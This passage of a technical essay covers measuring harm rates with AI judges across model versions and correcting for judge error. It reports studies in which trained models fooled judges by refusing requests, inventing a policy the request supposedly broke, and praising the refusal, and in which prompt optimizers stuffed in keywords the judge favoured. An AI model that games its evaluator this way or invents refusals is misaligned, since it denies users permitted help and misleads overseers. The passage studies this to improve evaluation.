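Thompson and colleagues also compared deaths, a check that did not depend on biopsies. They reasoned that if finasteride had caused new high-grade cancers, more men in that group should eventually die. The 15-year survival rates were 78.0% on finasteride and 78.2% on placebo. However, they did not know the cause of most deaths, and prostate cancer causes too few deaths for a moderate increase to show up in overall survival.

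A later follow-up used records that listed causes of death. After a median of 18.4 years, 42 men in the finasteride group and 56 in the placebo group had died of prostate cancer. The ASCO Post's *Long-Term Effects of Finasteride vs Placebo on Prostate Cancer Mortality* reports a hazard ratio, which compares the death rates over time, of 0.75 (95% interval 0.50 to 1.12). SWOG, the research network that ran the trial, wrote in *The Final Verdict on Finasteride* (2019) that the results eliminated the concern, although the FDA's warning was still in place.

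The interval makes a large increase in deaths unlikely but is compatible with an increase of up to about 12%. The death counts also don't prove that better detection accounts for all the extra high-grade cancers. Finasteride could have caused a few dangerous cancers while preventing others, or earlier detection could have saved some of the men with dangerous cancers.

### Training against the judge that does the evaluation

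Finasteride improved detection as a side effect. Training against a judge can reduce the judge's sensitivity more directly, because a model gets the same reward for harmful output that the judge misses as for harmless output.

Developers can easily overlook this if the judge used in training also does the evaluation. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), for example, used an AI judge to provide the scores for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward outputs that earn high scores. The same judge also scored examples kept out of training, and both sets of scores rose together. This is evidence that the model had not just memorized its training prompts. But a judge that overlooks a fault on training prompts will probably overlook it on new ones too. The paper acknowledges that it has no independent measurements of how well the judge agrees with people.

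In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its quality scores. They then used the smaller judges to train other models. When these judges scored without reasoning first, their scores for the trained models kept rising while the reference judge's scores began to fall, so an evaluator who saw only the smaller judges' scores would have reported steady improvement.

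Models trained with reasoning judges scored highly with the reference judge, but partly by deceiving it. They refused the user's request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then called the refusal appropriate. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On a creative writing test that GPT-4.1 judged, a small Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Such refusals are harmless, so they misled the judges about quality, not harm. But an evaluator still can't assume that a judge is safe from such tricks just because the developer didn't use it in training.

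High accuracy before training does not guarantee that a judge will resist exploitation during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two judges of math answers and found that the one with higher accuracy before training was exploited in more training runs.

Automatic prompt rewriting can also exploit a judge, without changing the model's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimizer rewrote an agent's prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of the judge's preferred keywords.

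There is less evidence from human raters. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), AI judges supplied both the reward and the evaluation scores. Three researchers rated 150 responses for harm without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The evaluation judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, but it rated some groups of responses as less harmful than they did. The paper concludes that the judge can track relative changes in harm during training but not absolute levels. Tracking changes this way requires the judge's error to stay about the same throughout training, and 150 responses from 11 models are too few to check this well.

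### From flat refusals to partial answers

Safety training can also replace refusals with careful partial answers, as OpenAI's safe-completion training does. The judge may then raise more false alarms because these answers look more harmful than refusals, and its sensitivity may fall because the remaining harms are subtler.

Suppose safety training lowers the true harm rate from 4% to 2%, while the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and its false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3%.

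| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 4.00% | 2.00% | −50% |
| Flagged rate | 4.56% | 4.14% | −9% |
| Rate after expert review of flags | 3.60% | 1.20% | −67% |

If the developer compares flagged rates, the extra false alarms make the reduction in harm look much too small, at 9%. Expert review of the flagged outputs removes the false alarms but not the extra misses, so the same outputs then give a reduction of 67%, which is too large.

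### Fresh labels on both checkpoints

The finasteride researchers could check biopsies only against the prostates of men who had surgery, but experts can read any of a model's outputs, including those the judge passed. The developer should therefore collect new validation labels on outputs from both checkpoints and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each.

Correcting flagged rates with error rates measured before safety training can make the comparison less accurate than leaving them uncorrected. In the first constructed case, an evaluator could apply the old error rates to both models by subtracting the false-positive rate of 2% from each flagged rate and dividing by a J of 0.88. This gives harm rates of 8.0% before training and 1.1% after, a reduction of 86%. The uncorrected flagged rates gave a reduction of 67%, and the true reduction was 50%.

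Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a test for whether an old correction still works. They fit the correction on one model's outputs, then compare the corrected scores with a small set of new reference labels from each other model. If the average error for a model is not close to zero, the evaluator should fit a new correction or not report absolute scores for that model. On 4,961 prompts, the correction worked for three other model setups but gave scores that were too high for a fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful. The reference labels came from GPT-5, not people, so the experiment tests the procedure more than the judge. They recommend repeating the check for new time periods as well as new models.

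The labels must also be ones that nobody used to improve the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports adjusting a judge's instructions on 15 cases until the judge matched the human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, it matched only 51.9%.

Experts should not know which checkpoint wrote an output, because they may expect the newer model to be safer. The evaluator can mix the two sets in random order and remove model names, dates and the judge's verdicts. Some experts may still recognize the trained model by how it refuses, so the evaluator should ask them afterward to guess which checkpoint wrote each output, and treat the blinding as failed if they guess better than chance.

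Developers should evaluate with a judge that they did not use in training or to choose a checkpoint. Picking the checkpoint that a judge flags least also favors outputs with harms that the judge misses. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) follows part of this advice by using GPT-OSS-120B only for evaluation. But one of its training judges was GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family, which may miss some of the same harms. A judge from another family would be better, though the results with GPT-4.1 suggest that even this does not replace human labels.

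### When the judge changes too

Months can pass between two safety tests, and in that time the developer may replace the judge or rewrite the judge's policy. If the developer uses a judge hosted online, the provider may also update it. Any of these changes can alter the flagged rate even if the model has not changed.

National statistics offices have a similar problem when the International Classification of Diseases changes. They code the same set of deaths under both the old and the new rules to see how much of a rise or fall in deaths from a given cause comes from the change in coding. An evaluator can do the same by having both versions of the judge score the same outputs. In this constructed example, each version of the judge scores the outputs of both checkpoints.

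| | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 9.0% | 7.0% | −2.0 points |
| New judge | 6.5% | 6.0% | −0.5 points |

A developer who scored the old checkpoint with the old judge and the new checkpoint with the new judge would report a fall from 9.0% to 6.0%. Part of that 3.0-point fall comes from changing the judge, since the fall is only 2.0 points when the old judge scores both checkpoints and 0.5 points when the new judge does.

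Rescoring only the old checkpoint's outputs with the new judge would remove the effect of the version change, but the evaluator would not learn that the two judges disagree about the improvement. If the differences are too large to be chance and each judge has the same error rates on both checkpoints, the new judge's J must be only a quarter of the old one's. If it is not, at least one judge's error rates changed with training, and the evaluator needs the expert labels to find out which judge's did.

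Double scoring is possible only if the developer has kept the old outputs and can still run the old judge. The developer should therefore save every output with its prompt, and score a set of outputs with both judges before retiring the old one.

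## Measuring judge error separately for each model

To find out whether a judge errs differently on two models, an evaluator needs expert labels on outputs from both. Experts can read only a small share of the outputs, so the evaluator has to choose which ones they label. The choice determines which of the judge's error rates the labels can measure, and a careless choice can make equal error rates look unequal.

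### Which outputs experts should read

An evaluator comparing two models should start by splitting the labels equally between them. Drawing at random from all the judged outputs is simpler, but it works badly when one model wrote most of them. If model A wrote 90%, 2,000 random labels would include only about 200 for model B. The standard error of the difference between the judge's two false-positive rates would then be about 1.7 times as large as with 1,000 labels per model.

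The evaluator can also sample by verdict, so that experts read a larger share of the flagged outputs than of the passed ones. The table compares two ways to allocate 1,000 labels for model B in the running example, where the judge flagged 288 of 10,000 outputs. The counts are expected values.

| | 1,000 random outputs | All 288 flagged outputs and 712 random passed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs found among the flagged | 9 | 90 |
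| Harmful outputs found among the passed | 1 | 0.7 |
| Standard error of the false-positive rate | 0.44 points | 0.14 points |
| Standard error of sensitivity | about 10 points | about 10 points |

Reading all the flagged outputs gives a much more precise estimate of the false-positive rate, because every false positive is a flagged output. It doesn't help with sensitivity, which also depends on the harmful outputs that the judge passed, because both plans find about one of those.

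### Labels chosen by verdict need weights

An evaluator who samples by verdict cannot calculate sensitivity and specificity directly from the labeled outputs, because flagged outputs are overrepresented among them. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive test, and it makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had unrecognized verification bias.

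Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends it to studies with several tests. Applied to a judge, it works as follows:

1. For each verdict, find the share of the labeled outputs that experts called harmful.
2. Apply that share to all the outputs with that verdict, including those the experts did not read.
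3. Calculate sensitivity and specificity from the completed two-by-two table.

This is the same as weighting each labeled output by the number of outputs it represents. It is valid if the experts read a random sample of the outputs with each verdict. In the table below, they read all of B's flagged outputs and every tenth output that passed.

| | Read: harmful | Read: harmless | Weight | Weighted: harmful | Weighted: harmless |
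|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 1 | 90 | 198 |
| Passed | 1 | 970 | 10 | 10 | 9,700 |
| Share flagged | 98.9% | 17.0% | | 90.0% | 2.0% |

Without the weights, the judge seems to catch nearly every harmful output and flag 17% of harmless ones. Weighting gives the true values, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

Unweighted rates can also differ between models even when the true rates are equal. If experts read 250 flagged and 250 passed outputs from each model, the unweighted false-positive rate would be about 34% on A and 41% on B, although the true rate is 2% on both. The gap appears only because a larger share of B's flags are false alarms.

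A study of medical records shows how much the weights can matter. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, examined how well diagnostic codes identified chronic hepatitis C at a US health center. They checked 77 patients with a code, of whom 47 were infected, and 341 without one, of whom 5 were. They reported a sensitivity of 90% (47 of 52 infected patients). But the group they wanted to study had 3,696 patients without a code. If those patients were infected at the same rate as the 341, the codes missed about 54 cases, and their sensitivity was about 46%.

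### Missed harms are hard to find

Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still unreliable when the sample contains few or no harmful outputs that the judge missed. In the running example, 31% of B's flagged outputs are harmful, but only about 1 in 970 of its passed outputs is. Suppose the judge has passed 10 harmful outputs from B, and experts read all of B's flagged outputs and a random 1,000 of its passed ones. Each missed harm they find stands for about ten, so the estimated sensitivity depends heavily on how many happen to be in the sample.

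| Missed harms found | Chance | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 100% |
| 1 | 39% | 90% |
| 2 | 20% | 82% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 76% or lower |

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found the same problem in simulations of medical tests with few false negatives.

The evaluator can improve the odds by looking where missed harms are likely to be. Suppose a second, stricter judge picks out 500 of B's passed outputs, and these include 8 of the 10 missed harms. Experts read all 500, plus a random sample of 500 from the other 9,212. About 89% of the time, they would find no harms in the random sample, and the evaluator would estimate a sensitivity of 92%. Otherwise they would usually find one, which would count as 18 because each sampled output represents about 18 of the 9,212, and the estimate would fall to 77%.

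The evaluator needs the random sample from the remainder, because otherwise they would be assuming that the two judges together miss nothing. The evaluator also has to record each output's chance of selection and weight the output by the inverse of that chance, as Landesberg and Narayan advise when labels are not spread evenly.

### The cost of estimating judge error

Lee and colleagues propose dividing the labels by what the experts decide, instead of by the judge's verdict. The evaluator first collects a pilot sample of 10 harmful and 10 harmless outputs to get rough error rates. The remaining labels then go where they shorten the confidence interval for the corrected harm rate most. In the notation used here, the rule is

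harmless labels / harmful labels ≈ (1/flagged rate − 1) × √(f / (1 − Se)).

For model B this gives a ratio of about 15, so 200 labels would cover roughly 12 harmful and 188 harmless outputs. In simulations with 1,000 test outputs and 200 labels, the rule gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

The rule is harder to use when harm is rare. Nobody knows an output's reference label before an expert reads it, so finding 12 harmful outputs from B by random sampling means reading about 1,200. Taking them from the flagged outputs would be quicker, but the judge would then appear to catch every one. The rule also assumes that the flagged rate is close to the true rate, as it is for an accurate judge. B's flagged rate is nearly three times its true rate, and without this assumption the best ratio would be about 46.

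Estimating the judge's error rates also adds uncertainty to the corrected harm rate. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied tests of whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. They proved that, when there are many judge labels, a test that estimates the judge's error rates from human labels always has less power than one given the exact rates, a difference they call the "Oracle Gap". In their main simulation, which used a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, the test with estimated rates outperformed a test using only the human labels only when the judge was accurate enough.

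The table shows the same drawback in the running example. The evaluator has the judge's labels on 10,000 of B's outputs and wants to estimate B's true harm rate, which is 1%.

| How the evaluator estimates B's harm rate | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Correct the flagged rate with exactly known error rates | 0.19 points |
| Correct it with error rates estimated from 1,000 random expert labels | 0.55 points |
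| Ignore the judge and count harms in the 1,000 random labels | 0.31 points |
| Read all 288 flags and 712 random passed outputs, then weight | 0.15 points |

If experts label a random sample of outputs, the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge and count the harms in the sample directly. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when correcting a judge's flagged rate beats counting directly. This judge meets it only if the true harm rate is above about 3%, however many outputs the judge labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of answers, met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. In the running example, having experts read the flagged outputs works much better than either use of random labels, because the flagged outputs include most of the harmful ones.

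Correcting scores with too few labels can also put models in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by how often people preferred their answers. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and 10% of the data used to measure its errors, the uncorrected scores gave exactly the right ranking in 86% of random splits of the data, and the corrected scores did so in only 46%. When 40% of the data was used to measure the judge's errors, correction raised the share of splits ranked exactly right from 61% to 75%.

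### Testing whether the errors are equal

An evaluator can test for unequal error by comparing the judge's false-positive rates on the two models, and then its sensitivities. A two-proportion test is adequate when each group has many errors, but Fisher's exact test is safer when errors are few. Both tests assume that the labeled outputs are a random sample or that the evaluator has accounted for the sampling weights.

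Regression can test both error rates at once. Let H be 1 if the reference label is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let M be 1 if model B wrote the output and 0 if model A did. The model is

log-odds of a flag = β₀ + β₁H + β₂M + β₃(H × M).

β₂ measures how the judge's false-positive rate differs between the two models, and β₂ + β₃ measures how its sensitivity differs. The judge's error rates are equal on both models only if β₂ and β₃ are both zero. Testing β₃ alone is a mistake, because β₃ is also zero when the judge is uniformly stricter with B. For example, its false-positive rate might rise from 2.0% to 2.9% and its sensitivity from 90% to 93%.

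Goldstein and colleagues use a regression of this form. When the data are sparse, they suggest exact or Firth logistic regression, which handle small counts better. Sampling by verdict changes only β₀ if the evaluator samples flagged and passed outputs in the same proportions for both models. Otherwise the regression needs weights.

The evaluator should also decide whether to test for equal error overall or on each prompt. Li points out that equal error in one sense doesn't imply it in the other, as the earlier examples with prompt categories and kinds of harm illustrate. All seven judges in Li's two main datasets failed a test of equal error within tasks. For an overall comparison of harm rates, only the overall error rates matter.

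Small differences between the judge's false-positive rates on two models take many labels to detect. By the sample-size formula used earlier, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% on one model and 4% on the other requires about 1,140 confirmed harmless outputs per model. Detecting the 0.9-point gap that would erase the difference between A and B requires about 4,600, which means reading about 4,700 random outputs from each model. That is about twice the 2,300 per model needed to compare the models on expert labels alone.

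Testing the false-positive rates takes less expert time if experts read only the outputs the judge flags. The judge still has to label 4,700 outputs from each model, but it flags only about 180 of them. Nearly all outputs are harmless, so the number of harmless ones hardly needs measuring.

There is no such shortcut for sensitivity. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80% takes about 200 harmful outputs per model, and getting that many from B would take a random sample of about 20,000 outputs.

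### Why a non-significant test is not enough

Shared calibration corrects both models with one set of error rates. Fiedler notes that calibrating two models separately doubles the number of labels, and advises checking the judge's quality on each model before deciding to share. A non-significant test does not show that sharing is safe, because with 500 harmless outputs per model, a test would miss the 0.9-point gap about 85% of the time.

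In Crayton's audit, for example, Fisher's test gave a p-value of 1.000 when comparing the false-positive rates under the Existence and Authority prompts (3 of 32 and 1 of 20). But a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −15 to +20 percentage points, so the data provide very little evidence about whether the rates are equal. Goldstein and colleagues argue that, given such uncertainty, unequal error should be the default assumption.

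Correcting a model's results with error rates that don't apply to it can make a comparison much less accurate. When Li corrected results for new versions of coding agents using error rates measured on the old versions, the error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of that rise may come from noise in the estimated rates, which the correction magnifies.

**Equivalence margins.** An equivalence test assumes the judge's error rates on the two models differ until the data show otherwise. The evaluator sets a margin in advance, a gap small enough not to threaten the conclusion, and treats the rates as equal only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within it. In the running example, a sensible margin for the false-positive rate might be 0.45 percentage points, half the gap that would erase the difference. If both rates were truly 2%, the evaluator would need about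 16,600 harmless outputs per model for an 80% chance of passing this test. Experts could again read only the flagged outputs, roughly 500 to 650 per model. Showing that sensitivities are within 10 points of each other would take about 150 harmful outputs per model, which are far harder to obtain.

**Partial pooling.** Another option is to combine each model's own estimate with the average over all models:

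pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here, s is the standard error of the model's own estimate and τ is how much the judge's error rate truly varies between models. Suppose the judge's estimated sensitivity is 80% on model B, with a standard error of 10 points, and averages 90% over many models. If τ is 5 points, w is 0.2 and the pooled estimate is 88%.

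Partial pooling reduces noise, but it also shrinks any real difference in judge error, which is what the evaluator is trying to measure. Two models are also too few to estimate τ, so the evaluator must take it from a larger set of models or try several values. As a related compromise, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into a constrained estimate, and a stratified version lets them vary between groups of outputs. Feng, Shen and colleagues likewise found that limiting the error rates to a plausible range reduces uncertainty. Such limits help only if they are correct for both models.

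### Auditing the average error

Landesberg and Narayan's audit, described earlier as a check on old corrections, tests whether a model's corrected scores are right on average, a simpler condition than equal sensitivity and specificity. They recommend 50 to 200 labels per model. In their experiment, they tested four models, each at a significance level of 0.0125 to allow for the number of tests. Only the deliberately unhelpful model failed, with corrected scores that were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini's corrected scores for its own code were too high by 0.065.

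The audit suits model comparisons because a bias in the average distorts the difference between two models. But extra false alarms and extra misses can cancel out, so a model can pass overall and still fail within a category of prompts. Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating the test within subgroups or bands of the judge's score.

When harms are rare, 200 labels are too few. For model B, the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting an average judge error of about 1.7 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller, even at the usual 5% significance level. That error is larger than B's entire harm rate. A model could pass such an audit and still have a judge error large enough to reverse the comparison.

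### When the experts err

Expert errors can also differ between models, and would then look like judge errors. Li cites Wen and colleagues' (2025) finding that training a model on human feedback can make people more likely to accept its wrong answers. When an evaluator compares a model before and after such training, the experts, like the judge, could therefore miss more of the trained version's failures.

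Weighting magnifies these mistakes. If experts wrongly called 0.2% of A's passed outputs harmful and made no mistakes on B's, the judge's estimated sensitivity on A would fall from 90% to about 82%, creating a false gap of eight points. A second expert should therefore check every passed output that the first one labels harmful, using the same rules for both models.

Hiding the model's identity and the judge's verdict from the experts, as when comparing two checkpoints, reduces the risk of biased labels. The evaluator should mix flagged and passed outputs in one queue, because an expert who knows that a batch contains only flagged outputs will expect to find harm. Every expert should also read outputs from both models. If one expert labels all of A's outputs and a stricter one labels all of B's, the difference in strictness will look like a difference between the models.

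The experts should label both models' outputs for the same prompts, so that differences between prompts aren't mistaken for differences in judge error. The evaluator can still sample by verdict by sorting the prompts into four groups (both outputs flagged, only A's, only B's, or neither), sampling from each group, and weighting the results by each group's share of all prompts. Using the same prompts also makes the comparison of harm rates more precise if the models tend to fail on the same ones.

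However, the judge's labels may then add little to the experts' labels. In Li's data, with reference labels on 80 shared tasks, adding the judge's labels narrowed the confidence interval for the difference by only 5%. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge has few differences to detect.

To check whether the experts' own errors depend on the model, the evaluator needs a second, independent label on a sample from each model. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to attempts to undermine their answers, compared a judge with human labels on 152 items, chosen to cover different models and outcomes. Two people labeled 30 of these items. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.395 between the two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between the people and the judge. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to ambiguous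 cases, but 30 items spread over several models are too few to show whether people disagree more about one model than another. If people do disagree more about one model, the evaluator should clarify the written policy and have the disputed outputs relabeled before blaming the judge for the gap.

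## Correcting the difference and the ratio

An evaluator who has estimated the judge's error rates on each model can work backward from the flagged rates to the true harm rates. The flagged rate equals f + J·p, so solving for p gives

corrected rate = (flagged rate − f) / J.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. To compare two models, the evaluator corrects each model's harm rate using the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate on that model, before taking the difference or the ratio.

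In one masking case, the judge flags 3.76% of each model's outputs, although A is truly harmful on 2% and B on 1%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 on both models, but its false-positive rate is 2.00% on A and 2.89% on B. The corrected rates are (3.76 − 2.00)/0.880 = 2.0% for A and (3.76 − 2.89)/0.871 = 1.0% for B. The table compares this separate calibration with shared calibration.

| Error rates used | Rate for A | Rate for B | Difference | Ratio |
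|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw flagged rates) | 3.76% | 3.76% | 0 | 1.0 |
| A's for both models | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0 | 1.0 |
| B's for both models | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Each model's own | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 point | 2.0 |

Some safety tests already use the formula. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within set boundaries under pressure to reach a goal, counts the violations that a program can verify and adds those that a judge finds among the remaining runs. Its judge flags too many runs, so the paper corrects the judge's count with error rates from a pilot audit. It reports the uncorrected figure as its main result and the corrected one as a sensitivity analysis.

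### Why shared calibration magnifies a mismatch

Suppose the evaluator corrects B's flagged rate, fB + JB·pB, with A's error rates. The result is (fB + JB·pB − fA)/JA. Subtracting the true rate pB leaves the error:

error in B's rate = [(fB − fA)·(1 − pB) + (SeB − SeA)·pB] / JA.

The bracketed term is the mismatch between the judge's errors on the two models, and the formula divides it by J. In the masking case, the mismatch is 0.89 × 0.99 = 0.88 points, and dividing it by a J of 0.88 gives an error of 1.0 point, which is as large as the true difference. With a J of 0.30, the same mismatch would produce an error of 2.9 points.

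Shared calibration also can't correct the direction of a comparison. The false-positive rate cancels when the evaluator subtracts one corrected rate from the other, so the corrected difference is the flagged difference divided by J. If the judge ranks the models wrongly and J is positive, shared calibration keeps the wrong ranking and enlarges the apparent gap. In the earlier reversal case, it would turn a flagged difference of −1.09 points into −1.22, although the true difference is +1.

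Fiedler shows that any method that recovers the true difference from shared calibration has to divide by J, not just the Rogan–Gladen formula. This is because the flagged difference is J times the true one if the judge's error rates are the same on both models.

### Uncertainty from the outputs and the labels

A corrected rate contains chance error from the judged outputs and from the validation labels. Lee and colleagues use the approximation

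variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²,

where q is the flagged rate, n is the number of judged outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful validation outputs. In their simulations with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 validation labels, intervals based on this formula contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

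When harm is rare, most of the uncertainty in a corrected rate usually comes from estimating the judge's false-positive rate. With 1,000 harmless validation outputs and 10,000 judged outputs, B's corrected rate of 1.0% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The corrected difference has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a typical 95% interval would run from −0.6 to 2.6 points. Calibrating the judge separately for each model gives the right difference on average here, but an interval that includes zero can't show that A is worse.

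The ratio is even less stable because B's corrected rate is in the denominator. If the evaluator overestimated B's false-positive rate by one standard error (0.53 points), the ratio would be 5.1 instead of 2.0. Underestimating it by the same amount would give 1.3. In about 1 in 20 validation samples, B's estimated false-positive rate would exceed its flagged rate, making its corrected harm rate negative.

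The bootstrap gives intervals for both measures without a separate formula for each. It redraws the data many times and records how much the answer varies:

1. Draw prompts with replacement from the judged set, and keep both models' outputs for each prompt together.
2. Redraw the validation outputs with replacement. If experts labeled both models on the same prompts, keep those pairs together too. If they sampled by verdict, redraw within each verdict and apply the weights again.
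3. Recalculate the error rates, the corrected rates, the difference and the ratio.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, as Fiedler does, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Keeping prompts paired matters when the models tend to fail on the same ones. In the masking case, if half of the prompts with a flagged output from A also had one from B, pairing would cut the standard error of the flagged difference from 0.27 to 0.19 points. The evaluator should also keep redraws in which B's corrected rate is zero or negative, even if the interval for the ratio then has no upper limit, because dropping them would make the ratio look more certain than it is.

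The bootstrap is misleading when a count is zero. If experts found ten harmful outputs and the judge flagged all ten, the count of missed outputs would be zero, and every redraw would give a sensitivity of 100%. *Advice on better utilization of validation data to adjust odds ratios* (Burstyn and Luta, 2025) instead recommends a beta distribution, which is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. For k successes in N trials, its parameters are k + 1 and N − k + 1, so ten out of ten gives a distribution with a mean of 92%.

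Burstyn and Luta also show that treating estimated error rates as exact can make the interval around a corrected estimate too narrow. They reanalyzed a study of night-shift work and breast cancer that had checked women's own reports against payroll records. With fixed error rates, the corrected odds ratio was 1.05 (95% interval 0.95 to 1.16). A simulation that let the error rates vary gave an interval of 0.48 to 1.31, and a Bayesian analysis gave 0.30 to 1.71, although all three analyses used the same validation data.

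*Handling misclassification in statistical analysis* (Hársfalvi, 2025) builds intervals for the difference and the ratio between two groups, each with its own estimated sensitivity and specificity. In a trial of dengue prevention in Mexico, the diagnostic test had correctly classified 54 of 57 infected samples and all 83 uninfected ones. Allowing for the uncertainty in those accuracy estimates still widened the interval for the risk ratio by 56%, from 0.91–1.43 to 0.83–1.63.

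The method is unreliable when a rate is close to zero. In Hársfalvi's example of an antibiotic against leptospirosis, 0.6% of treated people and 4.9% of the placebo group tested positive. The test's estimated false-positive rate was 4.1%, so the corrected rate for treated people would be negative. With fixed error rates, the corrected difference was 8.3 points, but the interval that allowed for uncertainty ran from −8.0 to 5.3, which excludes that estimate. Hársfalvi advises against using the method when either rate is near zero. Many harm rates are near zero, so an evaluator should first simulate data with similar rates and check how often the chosen interval contains the true value.

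### Adding the gap between experts and judge

Prediction-powered inference corrects the flagged rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. With 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless,

estimate = flagged rate on all outputs + average of (expert label − judge label) on the labeled outputs.

The added term estimates the judge's signed error and removes it. In the masking case, the average gap is −1.76 points on A and −2.76 points on B, so the estimates are 3.76 − 1.76 = 2.0% and 3.76 − 2.76 = 1.0%.

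The evaluator needs labels from each model because the gap is specific to each model. Correcting both flagged rates with A's gap would leave the difference between them unchanged. The evaluator needs both sets of labels even when the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, because the gap is a signed error that also depends on the harm rate.

A refined version, called PPI++, chooses how much weight to give the judge:

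estimate = harm rate among the labeled outputs + λ × (flagged rate on all outputs − flagged rate on the labeled outputs).

If the labeled sample has a larger share of flagged outputs than the full set, it probably also has a larger share of harmful ones, so the method lowers the estimate. Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the basic version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With many judged outputs, the weight that gives the most precise estimate is about J·p(1 − p)/[q(1 − q)], or 0.24 for B in the masking case. As J approaches zero, so does this weight, and the estimate comes to depend only on the experts' count. The Rogan–Gladen correction becomes unstable as J approaches zero because it divides by J. Fiedler also proves that sharing PPI++ labels between models without bias requires setting λ to 1/J, which turns the method into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

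Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, prediction-powered inference requires the labeled outputs to be a random sample of the model's outputs, or to be weighted to match one. Suppose half of the validation outputs are harmful because the evaluator looked for harmful examples. With Se 0.90 and Sp 0.98, the judge flags 46% of the validation outputs, so the correction adds 4 points, and the estimate for model B in the running example would be 2.88 + 4 = 6.9% instead of 1%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the prediction-powered estimate was biased whenever the true rates in the validation and test data differed, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate was unbiased provided that the judge's error rates were the same in both.

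### Correcting by precision

An evaluator who has expert labels only on flagged outputs can estimate precision but not sensitivity or specificity. Green (1983), in *Use of predictive value to adjust relative risk estimates biased by misclassification*, proposed a correction for medical studies in this position, where confirming a diagnosis may take an invasive procedure. Brenner and Gefeller (1993), in *Use of the Positive Predictive Value to Correct for Disease Misclassification*, derived point estimates and intervals for a correction of this kind. For two models, it is

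corrected ratio = (flagged rate of A × precision on A) / (flagged rate of B × precision on B).

Each product is the rate of confirmed harms, Se·p. The correction therefore allows the false-positive rate to differ between the models but requires the same sensitivity on both. Brenner and Gefeller found in simulations that the correction performed satisfactorily even with small samples. In the masking case, precision is 48% on A and 24% on B, which gives the true ratio of 2. The corrected difference is 0.9 points instead of the true 1.0, because precision does not account for the harms that the judge missed.

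The evaluator needs a separate precision figure for each model. Multiplying both flagged rates by A's 48% would leave their ratio unchanged at 1. Even when the judge's error rates are the same on both models, its precision is higher on the model with the higher harm rate. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* warns against calculating predictive values directly from studies that oversample people with the disease. In the running example, the judge would have a precision of 98% on a validation set that was half harmful, but its precision on model B's actual outputs is only 31%.

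### Fiedler's tests of shared and separate correction

Fiedler compared these methods in simulations where one model was truly 5 points more accurate than the other. The simulations varied the judge's J and its difference between the two models (ΔJ). On each model, the judge's sensitivity equaled its specificity.

With ΔJ fixed at 0.05, intervals from the shared Rogan–Gladen correction contained the true difference too rarely even when J was moderate, and more rarely still as J fell. Separate correction removed much of the bias but was often too imprecise to be competitive. PPI++ intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should at every J. When J was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, shared correction produced more bias than no correction.

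Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The reference labels came from the answer key, and one third of the questions served as validation data. The positive label in this study is "correct", so sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Swapping the labels exchanges sensitivity and specificity but leaves J unchanged.

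The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The PPI++ row uses the same number of labels as separate correction.

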